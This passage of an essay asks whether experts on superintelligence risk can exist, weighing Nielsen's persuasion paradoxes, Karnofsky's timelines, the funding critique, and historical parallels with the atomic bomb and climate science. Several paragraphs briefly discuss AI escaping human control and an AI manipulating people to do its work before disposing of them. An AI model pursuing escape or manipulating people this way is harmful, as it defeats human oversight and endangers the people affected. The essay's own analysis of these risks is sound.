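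A failed test also has limits. It shows that the behaviour is possible in that model, but the set-up may have been artificial, and a stronger model might be better trained or understand its instructions better. Bengio and colleagues say that the evidence is now robust on harms from AI-generated media and on cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but that researchers studying risks from future capabilities rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

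### Three obstacles to a decisive argument

Where experiments can't settle a question, people have to rely on argument. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who wrote a leading textbook on quantum computing, spent several months in 2023 trying to work out what he thought about the risk from superintelligence. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), he concludes that the risk is real but doubts that his reasons will change anyone's mind. At first he blamed the lack of a decisive argument on the poor quality of other people's work, but he later decided that the subject itself presents three obstacles to such an argument, which he calls persuasion paradoxes.

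The most convincing argument that a superintelligence could cause human extinction would itself be dangerous, because it would explain, step by step, how to do it. Publishing a cheap and easy recipe for an antimatter bomb, for example, would be a much better argument than saying that an AI might find one, but it would also let anyone build the bomb. An investor complained to Nielsen that the pessimists never describe in convincing detail how things will go wrong. Nielsen replies that we should be thankful for their vagueness.

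This obstacle is narrower than he suggests, because specialists can examine dangerous details in private, as governments do with weapon designs. In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They did not need to publish a recipe to reach that decision. But secrecy means that outsiders must take the specialists' word for it, and someone with no good argument can also claim that the details are too dangerous to share.

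Another obstacle is that a convincing argument for the risk would help prevent the disaster. If someone around 1940 had convincingly shown that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. The warning would then never have come true, and critics could have said it was wrong. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by predicting what will happen if nobody acts, but once people do act, that forecast can only be checked with a theory that has passed other tests. Chemists could do this for the ozone layer because they understood the reactions that destroy ozone, but there is no comparable theory for superintelligence.

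The last obstacle follows from the definition of superintelligence. If a human can describe a route to catastrophe in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote of "an opaque wall across the future". Nielsen borrows the image but thinks people can see a little way through the wall. A superintelligence could not break the laws of physics or prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and it probably could not solve certain problems that computer scientists believe are intractable.

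A beginner at chess can predict that a grandmaster will beat him without predicting the moves, because grandmasters have beaten thousands of beginners and chess has fixed rules and a definite winner. A common argument is that people can likewise predict the outcome of dealing with a superintelligence without predicting its steps. But they have no record of such dealings, and they don't agree that a superintelligence would be an opponent at all.

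Nielsen's obstacles also make it hard to show that the risk is small. If nobody can describe how a disaster would happen, that is a weak reason not to expect one, weaker than it would normally be, because people who could describe it ought to keep quiet and the likeliest route may be one that no human would think of. In a 2023 essay in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers at Google and universities in Montreal, write that the unknowns "grow exponentially" as forecasts reach further ahead, but they also call extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". If the unknowns grow that fast, they are a reason to doubt confident reassurance as well as confident alarm.

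Richards and colleagues give an argument for their low estimate that observers can partly check. They point out that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. An AI would have little reason to get rid of humanity before machines ran the mines, power stations and factories by themselves, and people would see this automation coming. They admit that an AI might manipulate people into doing its work. They propose training the public and building software to resist manipulation by present systems, but this answer is less convincing against a far more capable one.

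### Is there a field?

The best-known case that no field of experts exists is Holden Karnofsky's essay *AI Timelines*, published in September 2021. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the research on the subject. The essay is about when "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, would arrive. He put the chance at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

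Karnofsky listed the questions behind such an estimate and the disciplines that bear on them. Comparing an AI model with a human brain takes some neuroscience as well as knowledge of AI. Judging whether AI could make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year takes growth economics and economic history. Estimating the chance of success from only the number of years and researchers already devoted to the problem takes probability theory and philosophy. No job or degree covers all of this. Karnofsky rejected relying on AI researchers alone, which he compared to asking energy companies to forecast the climate.

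He also doubted that these questions suited a university department. Political scientists study how governments and voters interact, and they leave predicting election winners to specialist forecasters. He thought predicting when transformative AI will arrive was more like the forecasters' job. His argument shows that no established discipline covers the date, but it does not establish whether anyone understands how a superintelligence would behave.

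The estimates Karnofsky drew on differed widely, which suggests how unsettled the subject was. One report for Open Philanthropy, which compared the computing power needed for AI with that of the human brain, put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80%. Another, which considered only how long people had been trying to build it and how much effort they had put in, put the chance at about 20%. The first report's author thought that anything from 2% to 45% might be defensible for 2036. In *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* (2022), Simon and Vasco found that Karnofsky had represented the reports fairly and that the reviewers seemed credible, but noted that six of his nine main sources came from his own organisation and that he hadn't explained how much weight he gave to each.

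Something more like a field has formed since then. World leaders asked for the *International AI Safety Report* at a summit in 2023, and over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Its senior advisers included Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up its own panel of 40 scientists and other experts to record where researchers agree and disagree.

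Both groups know a great deal about present AI and claim much less about superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were improving in relevant areas. They included four OECD scenarios for the years to 2030, which range from stagnation to faster progress than today. The scenarios help governments plan, but their range shows that experts can rule out little.

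The two groups' agreement should count for less than if they were independent, because Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second, and the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir belong to both.

The people running these bodies do not describe a mature science. The UN panel calls the institutions needed to assess AI independently "embryonic". When it published its report, Bengio said that AI capabilities were outpacing scientific understanding, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. The leaders of the Safety Report have started issuing updates between editions because, in the words of their article's title in Transformer, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing loss-of-control risk as a research priority, which implies that researchers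 have not yet worked out how to do it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, take the experts' disagreement as evidence that the field is immature. In *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!*, a supplement to their 2025 book, they compare AI research to alchemy and say that specialists in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. They guess that practically every scientist on the Manhattan Project would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, by contrast, disagree even about whether superintelligence is dangerous.

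They add that an immature science is usually safe. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter were nowhere near building a nuclear bomb, because nobody can build one without understanding how it works. They think AI is different because companies "grow" their systems by training them on data, and can make them more powerful without knowing how they work. If they are right, the lack of an established science is no reason to worry less about AI.

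Disagreement is a less reliable sign of immaturity than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Economics is a mature discipline, yet economists disagree about whether AI will cause lasting unemployment. Some questions stay open because they are hard or because the outcome depends on choices not yet made. If the field is at the stage of alchemy, that should also reduce confidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's own forecast, which has no more mature science to draw on. They partly accept this, writing that disagreement does not establish their thesis and that readers have to judge the arguments for themselves.

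### No evidence, no consensus, no experts

The remaining premise, that there are no experts without an established science, is the weakest. The Cumbrian sheep farmers had expertise without a science, and people can know much more than others about part of a subject before anyone has organised it into a discipline. So even if there is no science of superintelligence, some people may still know more about it than others. People also often say there is no such science when they mean that there is no evidence or no consensus, which are separate claims.

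Evidence can exist long before a consensus. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions would warm the Earth. The Planned Obsolescence essay dates the scientific consensus to about eighty years later. Its writer compares science to a court, which excludes even informative rumours about a defendant because admitting them would lead to worse mistakes overall. By that standard, the arguments about superintelligence are speculative, as Arrhenius's was, but that does not make them wrong.

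Experts can also disagree despite having plenty of evidence. Nielsen gives the example of quantum mechanics, which physicists have tested to many decimal places. After a century, they still disagree about what happens when someone makes a measurement, but they are still considered experts on the theory. Conversely, the Paris professors of 1348 agreed with one another but had no expertise.

There is some evidence about superintelligence, most of it indirect. There is no consensus on the danger, and in 2023 Richards and colleagues wrote that AI researchers did not even agree that superintelligence was possible. There are experts on related subjects, such as how present models behave, how fast they improve and how well hospitals or computer networks would withstand an attack. Some people have also studied the arguments about superintelligence for decades and are experts in Goldman's weak sense.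 No one has shown the stronger kind of expertise, a record of being right about what a superintelligent machine would do.

Nobody is an expert on how a superintelligence would behave, because there are no cases to observe and no theory has been tested on anything similar enough. This argument is weaker for forecasts of when one might be built, because current systems are steps towards it and researchers can measure how fast they are improving.

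### Money and influence

Some critics think superintelligence is taken seriously because of the money behind it. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that talk of superintelligence has very little to do with scientific consensus. He traces the idea from Cold War strategists through internet forums to Bostrom's book, which he says contains no technical AI research. In his account, the idea then spread because effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by calculation, gave it money and access to power. Philanthropists funded research centres, the centres advised governments, and young researchers followed the grants. He says AI companies joined in because a firm that claims to be building something godlike can ask for enormous investment and present itself as humanity's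 guardian.

Much of this is true. A funder that pays people to study a danger will tend to attract people who already believe in it, so a large number of worried specialists is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, Karnofsky headed Open Philanthropy, and his essay relied mainly on reports that the foundation had produced. Outside reviewers help, but Open Philanthropy also chose the reviewers.

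But who funds an idea doesn't determine whether it is true. Tobacco companies paid for misleading research on smoking, and people found that it was misleading by checking it against other evidence. Sceptics can likewise check experiments on AI models by repeating them. There is little to check in arguments about superintelligence, so O'Sullivan's suspicion has more force there.

His explanation also leaves out that Turing and Good wrote about machines surpassing people decades before effective altruism existed. Companies now also have a financial reason to play down the risks, because they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and could lose a great deal if governments took the warnings seriously enough to stop them. O'Sullivan reads the companies' warnings as a bid for power and their continued building as proof that they don't mean it. Some executives may well be insincere,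 but that would not explain why researchers with no company to promote are worried.

O'Sullivan concedes that abstract work on superintelligence helped clarify control problems that later informed AI safety policy. He also writes that people do not yet understand what kind of systems they are building, and concludes that it is reckless to put so much public money and attention into one speculative future. That is a reasonable argument about budgets, but if people do not understand these systems, they have no basis for saying the systems will stay harmless as they become more powerful.

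## What does the case of nuclear explosives in 1944 show?

In 1944 nobody had set off a nuclear explosive, but thousands of scientists in the United States were working on one, and some of them were plainly experts on the subject. So people can be experts on something that doesn't exist yet, and the fact that no superintelligence exists doesn't by itself show that nobody is an expert on it.

People also draw the opposite lesson from this history. An admiral who knew ordinary explosives well was certain that the atomic bomb would not work, and some of the best physicists had earlier doubted that the atom would ever yield useful energy. Whether AI researchers are more like the bomb's designers or the admiral depends on what the designers had that the admiral lacked.

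### How physicists could study a bomb that did not exist

When a neutron splits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Let k be the average number of further splittings, or fissions, that each fission causes. Starting from a single fission, the number after n generations is

N = kⁿ.

One fission releases about 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, far too little to notice. But if each fission causes two more (k = 2), the 80th generation has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ fissions. These consume less than half a kilogram of uranium and release as much energy as 9,000 tons of TNT. The whole chain takes about a millionth of a second.

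By 1944 physicists had tested much of this. They had measured how readily neutrons of different speeds split each material. Since December 1942 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had also been running reactors, holding k at 1 so that energy came out steadily. Although these reactors relied on slow neutrons and a bomb would rely on fast ones, they proved that chain reactions happen, and the same nuclei would split in both.

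Physicists also found mistakes by measuring. In 1944 those at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, found that plutonium from a reactor contained an impurity that would start the chain reaction too early. Their simplest design, which fired one piece of material into another down a gun barrel, would work with uranium but fizzle with plutonium. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the director, Robert Oppenheimer, reorganised the laboratory that July around a much harder design called implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord suggests in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that it may have been lucky nobody foresaw the problem sooner, because the project might then have given up on plutonium.

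### What they predicted

The early forecasts improved quickly. In May 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that an explosive chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium, or 13 tons with a layer around it to reflect neutrons back. Nine months later Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, estimated that a pound or two of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough for a chain reaction with fast neutrons. In July 1941 a British government committee settled on 10 kilograms, which it expected to explode with the force of 3,600 tons of TNT.

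The Hiroshima bomb contained about 51 kilograms of uranium-235 and exploded with the force of about 13,000 tons of TNT, or about 250 tons per kilogram. The committee had predicted 360 tons per kilogram. Its cost forecast was far worse. It expected a plant that could make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million, but Ord calculates that the American plants cost more than 40 times as much.

One forecast from 1944 was very accurate. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told the Secretary of War that autumn that a bomb equivalent to about 10,000 tons of TNT could be demonstrated before 1 August 1945. *A Momentous Rush to Judgment*, in Notre Dame Magazine, reports that he also warned that the American and British monopoly would last three or four years at most. The first test took place on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. General Leslie Groves,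 who ran the American project, expected the Soviets to need about twenty years. He knew as much about the project as Bush did, but how long the Soviets would take depended on their industry, priorities and spies.

Groves forecast the bombs themselves more accurately. In April 1945, he wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that the uranium bomb would be ready about 1 August and would yield the equivalent of 8,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. He was so confident in it that he planned no test. The Air Force dropped it on 6 August, and its yield was within his range.

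Groves was much less sure of implosion. The project had hoped for an implosion bomb by late spring, and he now reported that scientific difficulties had ended that hope. The expected yield also kept changing. It was 1,000 tons in the autumn of 1944, according to Atomic Archive, and about 5,000 by April 1945, after new calculations by the theoretical group under Hans Bethe.

Before the Trinity test of the implosion bomb, the scientists held a betting pool on its yield. Norman Ramsey bet on zero, Oppenheimer on 300 tons, the explosives specialist George Kistiakowsky on 1,400, Bethe on 8,000 and Edward Teller on 45,000. Isidor Rabi, who arrived late and took the last number left, won with 18,000.

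The formula above explains why these guesses vary so widely. The energy of the explosion pushes the plutonium apart, which ends the chain reaction. If k is about 2, letting the reaction run for one more generation roughly doubles the yield. Teller's guess was 150 times Oppenheimer's, a difference of only about seven generations, or less than a ten-millionth of a second. The physicists understood the process well but still could not predict how big the explosion would be.

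Even measuring the yield afterwards was hard. Fermi dropped scraps of paper as the blast wave reached him and estimated 10,000 tons from how far they moved, about 40% of the modern value according to *Fermi at Trinity* (2021). Two days later, *The Test* (Groves, 1945) reported at least 15,000 to 20,000 tons. The long-standing official figure was 21,000. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) raised it to 24,800, give or take 2,000, based on analysis of the glassy sand left by the explosion. Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon also analysed such glass in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device* (2026), but got only 9,100, give or take 4,500. They note that this agrees reasonably well with the yield from the plutonium core alone; much of the rest came from uranium packed around it.

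On the usual figures, the forecast of April 1945 was too low by a factor of four or five. Groves wrote that the test had exceeded "the most optimistic expectations of anyone", which was not quite true, given Teller's bet. The physicist Ernest Lawrence, whose note Groves enclosed, was amazed that everything went "so exactly as their calculations had predicted". He had asked the designers what the explosion would be like, and they had described it correctly.

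### Would the air catch fire?

The physicists also had to judge whether the bomb might kill everyone. In the summer of 1942 Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth. He wondered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. According to the historian Peter Kuznick, Compton concluded that if there was any such possibility, the bombs must never be made.

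The question had an answer that physicists could calculate. A fire of this kind spreads only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Define a safety factor

S = energy lost / energy gained.

If S is above 1, the air cools and the fire dies. Calculations in 1942 soon persuaded Teller and the others that the danger was not real. In a fuller calculation, finished in 1946, Teller and two colleagues deliberately exaggerated how easily nitrogen fuses. Even so, S fell no lower than about 1.6, and only at a temperature far beyond the reach of the bombs then under consideration. They nevertheless called for more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

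The 1944 case is probably the best precedent for expert knowledge of an existential risk. Nobody had seen an atmosphere catch fire, but the physicists correctly worked out that a nuclear explosion would not ignite ours. Ord gives them credit for checking but thinks the conditions were poor, because secrecy ruled out outside review and the physicists badly wanted their own side to have the weapon. He would have liked a separate team to repeat the analysis and another to argue against going ahead.

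Ord's main evidence that they could have been wrong is a later test called Castle Bravo. In 1954 American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb that contained two kinds of lithium, one of which contributed a great deal to the explosion though they had assumed it would contribute nothing. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the expected yield as 6 megatons and the actual yield as 15, and says he is glad they got this calculation wrong and the nitrogen one right.

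The bomb calculation was more vulnerable to error than the one by Teller's group, because the bomb's designers needed an accurate number. Teller's group needed only to show that S stayed above 1, so they could deliberately overestimate every danger they knew about. But overestimating known reactions doesn't protect against a reaction that nobody has considered, and the designers of Castle Bravo had overlooked one.

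### An expert in explosives

Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, presided over the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes his verdict on the atomic bomb: "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." The wording comes from Harry Truman's 1955 memoirs. In Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), Leahy makes the remark to Truman when Truman is already president. Truman took office on 12 April 1945, so Leahy was speaking in 1945, not 1944, and the first test was at most about three months away.

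Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the Naval Academy and had long experience of the navy's weapons. But everything he knew about explosives concerned chemical reactions, which rearrange the electrons around atoms and leave the nuclei unchanged, whereas a nuclear bomb splits nuclei. Nielsen points out that the Hiroshima bomb sounds absurd to anyone who doesn't know the physics, because it destroyed a city by pushing two lumps of metal together quickly. By weight, plutonium is about three million times as explosive as TNT.

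Leahy also knew that people better placed to judge disagreed with him, because the government had taken their advice and was spending about $2 billion on the bomb. He could have asked them what they had measured.

Nielsen uses the story to warn people who are confident that society will adapt to superintelligence in time. It shows that a well-informed person can fail to foresee a sudden change. It is weaker evidence that experts in general fail to foresee such changes, because the people who worked on the bomb did see it coming.

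### Moonshine and a remote possibility

Leahy's mistake is easy to explain because he was outside the field, but other doubters were at its centre. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, made the "moonshine" remark about atomic energy that Dafoe and Russell later used against Etzioni. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the remark in a newspaper. He later wrote that experts who say something can't be done had always irritated him. While waiting at a traffic light, he realised that an element which absorbed one neutron and gave off two could sustain a chain reaction. He did not know of any such element, and nobody recognised fission until the end of 1938.

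Rutherford's colleague Frederick Soddy had long thought that atomic energy might be usable, and H. G. Wells had based a novel about atomic bombs on Soddy's ideas. A writer for UnHerd asks what an educated layperson of the 1930s should have believed when two eminent scientists disagreed. Rutherford had a good argument, because experimenters had to fire so many protons to hit one lithium nucleus that they put in far more energy than they got out. He was right about the method he knew, but Szilard's chain reaction would use neutrons, which nuclei do not repel because neutrons have no electric charge. The reaction would also produce the neutrons it needed to continue.

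In 1939, after the discovery of fission, Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". Less than four years later he supervised the first one. Ord, in his book *The Precipice*, and Yudkowsky, in an essay arguing that there will be no clear warning before AGI arrives, both use Rutherford and Fermi to show that a confident dismissal deserves little weight. Both also cite Wilbur Wright, who recalled predicting in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. He and his brother flew in 1903.

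The published reply is that these stories are hand-picked and less clear than they look. When Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by a remote possibility, Fermi said 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote if it means we may die of it. If Fermi gave 10% to ten such ideas and one of them worked, he would have been perfectly calibrated. His choice of words was misleading, but we can't conclude from a single outcome that his probability was wrong.

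Rutherford's case is also less clear than the usual version suggests. Szilard may have had his idea some days after the speech, and the speech helped to provoke it, so the timing was no coincidence. Rutherford may not have meant what he said. He privately told a minister he had a hunch that nuclear energy might one day decide a war, and some historians suspect he wanted to discourage people from pursuing it. Ord mentions these complications, and replies that leading scientists' public statements were a poor guide whatever they privately believed.

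The choice of examples is a more serious problem. If eminent scientists had dismissed a thousand inventions and been right about 990, anyone looking for failures could still find three or four striking stories. The anecdotes therefore show that experts can be badly wrong about what is possible, but not how often. A defender can answer that few inventions change the world. If flight and nuclear energy are two of the hundred most important, then leading experts misjudged at least 2% of them, and perhaps many more. That is enough reason not to treat experts' dismissal of a danger as proof of safety, though it doesn't justify believing every claim they dismiss.

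Szilard and Fermi disagreed less about the physics than about what caution required. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought "the conservative thing" was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume that one would happen and take precautions. Ord noticed the same confusion at a 2015 conference on AI safety. AI researchers thought the conservative assumption was that progress would not be faster than expected, while safety specialists thought it was that progress would be faster.

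### Which of them do AI researchers resemble?

AI researchers' expertise is closer to superintelligence than Leahy's was to the atomic bomb. If somebody builds a superintelligent machine by improving today's systems, the people who build those systems will know more about it than an expert in an older technology would. But AI researchers lack the kind of theory that made the Los Alamos physicists experts on a bomb nobody had seen. The physicists could measure how neutrons behaved in a laboratory and use the results to calculate what neutrons would do in a bomb. AI researchers have scaling laws, but they have no equation for calculating how a superintelligent model would behave from measurements of a present one.

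Nielsen recalls that relativity offended his intuitions as a teenager, but the evidence for effects such as time dilation, in which moving clocks run slow, forced him to accept it. The same evidence convinced other physicists, who settled the matter quickly. In the debate over superintelligence, by contrast, he sees people change their minds about small things but rarely about the big ones, because no comparable evidence forces them to.

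AI researchers do have plenty of measurements, and these help most with timing. Yet Groves had an advantage here too. He could date his uranium bomb because he knew roughly how much uranium it needed (M), how much he had (m) and how much his plants produced each month (r). The remaining time was

t = (M − m)/r.

AI researchers can estimate r, the speed of progress, for some abilities. They do not know M, how much progress AGI requires, or whether it also requires a discovery that nobody has made. A physicist in 1933 who tried to predict when the atomic bomb would be built would have had the same problem, because fission was still unknown. So 1944 is a suitable comparison if the main ideas for AGI are already in place, but 1933 is a better one if something essential is missing. We can't tell from history which is the case.

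Secrecy makes 1944 a poor model for using expert opinion. The people who understood the bomb could not speak about it, and even Truman, as vice-president, did not know how it worked. A newspaper survey of physicists that year would have reached mainly people who knew little about the bomb or were not allowed to discuss it. AI companies also keep secrets, but their researchers argue in public, sign statements and answer surveys, and outsiders can test many of their systems. Their judgments are therefore easier to check than those of the physicists who ruled out the possibility that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

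The comparison is weakest for forecasts of consequences. Once the Los Alamos physicists knew a bomb's yield, they could estimate how far away it would flatten a house, but they did not expect many people to survive the blast and then die of radiation sickness, as happened in Japan. Their political forecasts were mixed. Ord thinks that some of the wisest early thinking about nuclear policy came from scientists, but many of them had joined the project to build a bomb before Germany, which was never close to having one. How dangerous a superintelligent machine would be depends largely on what it tries to do and how people react. Physicists in 1944 faced no technical question like that, because a bomb does not respond to the people around it.

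A post on the economics site Econlib changes the history to make it more like the case of AI. It asks readers to suppose that the scientists of 1945 could not say how much the first atomic bomb would destroy, and that anything from one building to the entire planet seemed possible. The writer worries that journalists can list brilliant people who fear AI and brilliant people who don't, much as they can list economists on both sides of the minimum wage. The real scientists were more uncertain than one might think, since their bets ranged from no explosion to one that could destroy a city. But they had used theory to rule out the destruction of the planet, and nobody has done the equivalent for superintelligence.

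Yudkowsky and Soares read the experts' disagreement as a sign of an immature field. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they also imagine physicists who can "grow" nuclear bombs without understanding how they work, and who make larger explosions each year. Two-thirds of the most decorated scientists say the devices may produce radiation that will kill great numbers of distant civilians, and ask everyone to stop. The other third calls this ridiculous and says people are always predicting doom. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would find this disagreement reassuring.

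That is reasonable, but everyone in the story knows the device is a bomb, so they already agree that larger ones are more destructive. AI sceptics dispute the equivalent claim, that more capable systems would be more dangerous in a way people could not control. Some of them also give arguments, such as that an AI would depend on people to run its power stations, while the story's sceptics give none. The two-thirds figure comes from a sample of three: Hinton, Bengio and LeCun.

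AI researchers repeat Leahy's mistake if they treat their knowledge of present systems as proof of what a very different machine could or could not do. They resemble the Los Alamos physicists more when they report what today's systems can do and how fast those systems are improving. When they predict how a superintelligence would behave, they are closer to the physicists of early 1939, who had good reason to take the bomb seriously but did not yet know whether it would need a few pounds of uranium or 44 tons.

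## How good is the comparison with climate science?

Climatologists have made public forecasts about the whole planet for more than fifty years, and anyone can compare them with what happened, which nobody outside Los Alamos could do with forecasts about the bomb. Climate science has also become the usual standard for expert agreement about a global danger. Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who tells him to come back when AI forecasting has hundreds or thousands of experts criticising one another, and a consensus like the one on climate change.

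A layperson today can reasonably accept that human emissions are warming the planet without checking the physics herself. In 1951, trusting the experts would have misled her, because a standard reference work for meteorologists treated the idea as refuted. AI researchers deserve similar trust only to the extent that they have what climatologists have gained since 1951.

### Why people can trust climatologists now

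The theory starts from ordinary physics. The ground gives off infrared radiation, and carbon dioxide in the air absorbs some of it. Radiation escapes to space most easily from the high, thin layers of the atmosphere. Adding carbon dioxide raises the height from which it escapes, and the air up there is colder and radiates less. The planet then takes in more energy than it loses until it has warmed enough to restore the balance. The extra heating, in watts per square metre, is about

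ΔF = 5.35 × ln(C/C₀),

where C₀ is the old concentration of carbon dioxide and C is the new one. Doubling the concentration gives 3.7 watts. The warming is then

ΔT = s × ΔF,

where s is how much the planet warms for each extra watt. It is harder to work out s than ΔF, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and the clouds may change too.

Several largely independent methods give similar estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which is much better evidence than agreement between colleagues who learned from the same textbook. According to the American Institute of Physics history *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), computer models in the 1980s gave about 3°C. A French and Soviet team drilled two kilometres into the Antarctic ice, which holds bubbles of ancient air, and their 150,000-year record also implied about 3°C. Geochemists later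 studied fossil leaves and old minerals going back hundreds of millions of years and again got 3°C, give or take a degree.

The measurements also cover a long period. Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa in Hawaii in the late 1950s, and the record continues today. Ice cores show that the concentration ranged from about 180 to 280 parts per million over the last four glacial cycles. By 1987 it had reached 350. In 2005 a team that had compiled ocean temperatures found that the seas were gaining heat at nearly one watt per square metre, about what the models had predicted.

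Climatologists also have a track record. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with the temperatures that followed. Ten matched the observed warming within the margin of error, four were too high and three were too low. But a model with the right s can still miss the temperature if its authors misjudged ΔF, which depends on how much fuel people burn. When the team compared warming per unit of extra heating, 14 of the 17 matched. They also scored the projections on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. The average score was 0.69 both for temperature and for warming per unit of extra heating.

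A projection that James Hansen of NASA published in 1988 shows why the distinction matters. His middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%. He had assumed that the extra heating would grow 27% faster than it did, partly because he expected more methane and halocarbons (a group of industrial gases) than there turned out to be. Correcting for that assumption leaves an overestimate of about a fifth, which is within the uncertainty.

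The projections from the 1970s are the most impressive, because the world then seemed to have been cooling for decades, and anyone extending that trend would have forecast more cooling. Some of these early modellers were also lucky that two of their errors partly cancelled. They ignored the time it takes to heat the oceans, which made their estimates of warming per watt too high, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their estimates of the extra heating too low.

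As this evidence grew, the UN's climate panel strengthened its wording from "very likely" in 2007 to "unequivocal" in 2021, according to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*. Measuring a consensus shows how much dissent is left after scientists have tested the alternatives, though Lynas (2021) concedes that a consensus does not strictly prove anything about the physical world.

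### The consensus of 1951

In 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. He was trying to explain the ice ages, not to warn anyone. A few degrees of warming did not seem bad in a country as cold as Sweden, and he thought the doubling would take about three thousand years at the rate people were then burning coal.

A few years later another Swedish scientist, Knut Ångström, had his assistant, Herr Koch, send infrared radiation through a tube of carbon dioxide. When Koch cut the amount of gas by a third, the absorption fell by no more than 0.4%. Ångström concluded that the air already held so much carbon dioxide that more would make almost no difference. The crude instruments of the time also suggested that water vapour was already blocking the same wavelengths.

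Koch's measurement was wrong, and the true figure was about 1%. But Ångström's worse mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single slab, like the gas in the tube. Even if the lower air blocks all the radiation it can, the planet's temperature depends on the thin upper layers. Arrhenius explained this in a long reply, which other scientists seem not to have noticed or understood.

Both men relied on simple models that left out most of the real climate. Arrhenius ignored changes in cloud cover, and Ångström ignored the atmosphere's layers. A scientist in 1900 had little way to tell which omission mattered more, and the few who followed the question mostly sided with Ångström.

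Two people later challenged that view without much success. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt of the US Naval Research Laboratory calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 4°C of warming, but he published in a journal that few meteorologists read. In 1938 Guy Callendar, a steam engineer who apparently took up meteorology as a hobby, argued that carbon dioxide had risen by about 10% in a century and was already warming the world. Most experts thought the oceans would absorb any excess. In 1951 the American Meteorological Society's *Compendium of Meteorology* reported that the carbon dioxide theory "was never widely accepted and was abandoned".

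That 1951 verdict came from specialists, but hardly anyone had studied the question. Weart writes in *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* that scientists learned almost nothing of value about it for more than half a century after 1896. The specialists had no reliable record of carbon dioxide levels and no past forecasts to judge themselves by. They agreed mainly because they had repeated the same objections for fifty years.

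Callendar's story doesn't clearly favour outsiders over experts. He was right that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but he couldn't yet prove it, though he thought he could. AIP attributes the warming up to 1940 mainly to natural causes, as his critics did, and judges that the critics reasoned well enough from what they knew.

### How climatologists earned their authority

Much of the new evidence came from research unrelated to global warming. In the 1940s and 1950s American weapons engineers needed to know how infrared radiation travels through air. Better instruments showed that the broad bands Ångström had seen were clusters of narrow lines with gaps between them, and that the most important lines of carbon dioxide did not coincide with those of water vapour. In 1956 the physicist Gilbert Plass used a computer to follow the radiation up through the atmosphere layer by layer. He found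 that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 3 to 4°C. His model was crude, but it refuted Ångström's objection.

The oceanographer Roger Revelle answered the objection about the oceans when he realised that the chemistry of seawater pushes much of the added carbon dioxide back into the air, so the surface can hold only about a tenth of what a simple calculation suggests. Revelle did not at first see how much this mattered, and other scientists found his paper hard to follow until two Swedish meteorologists explained it in 1959. The next year Keeling reported, from only two full years of Antarctic data, that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air was rising.

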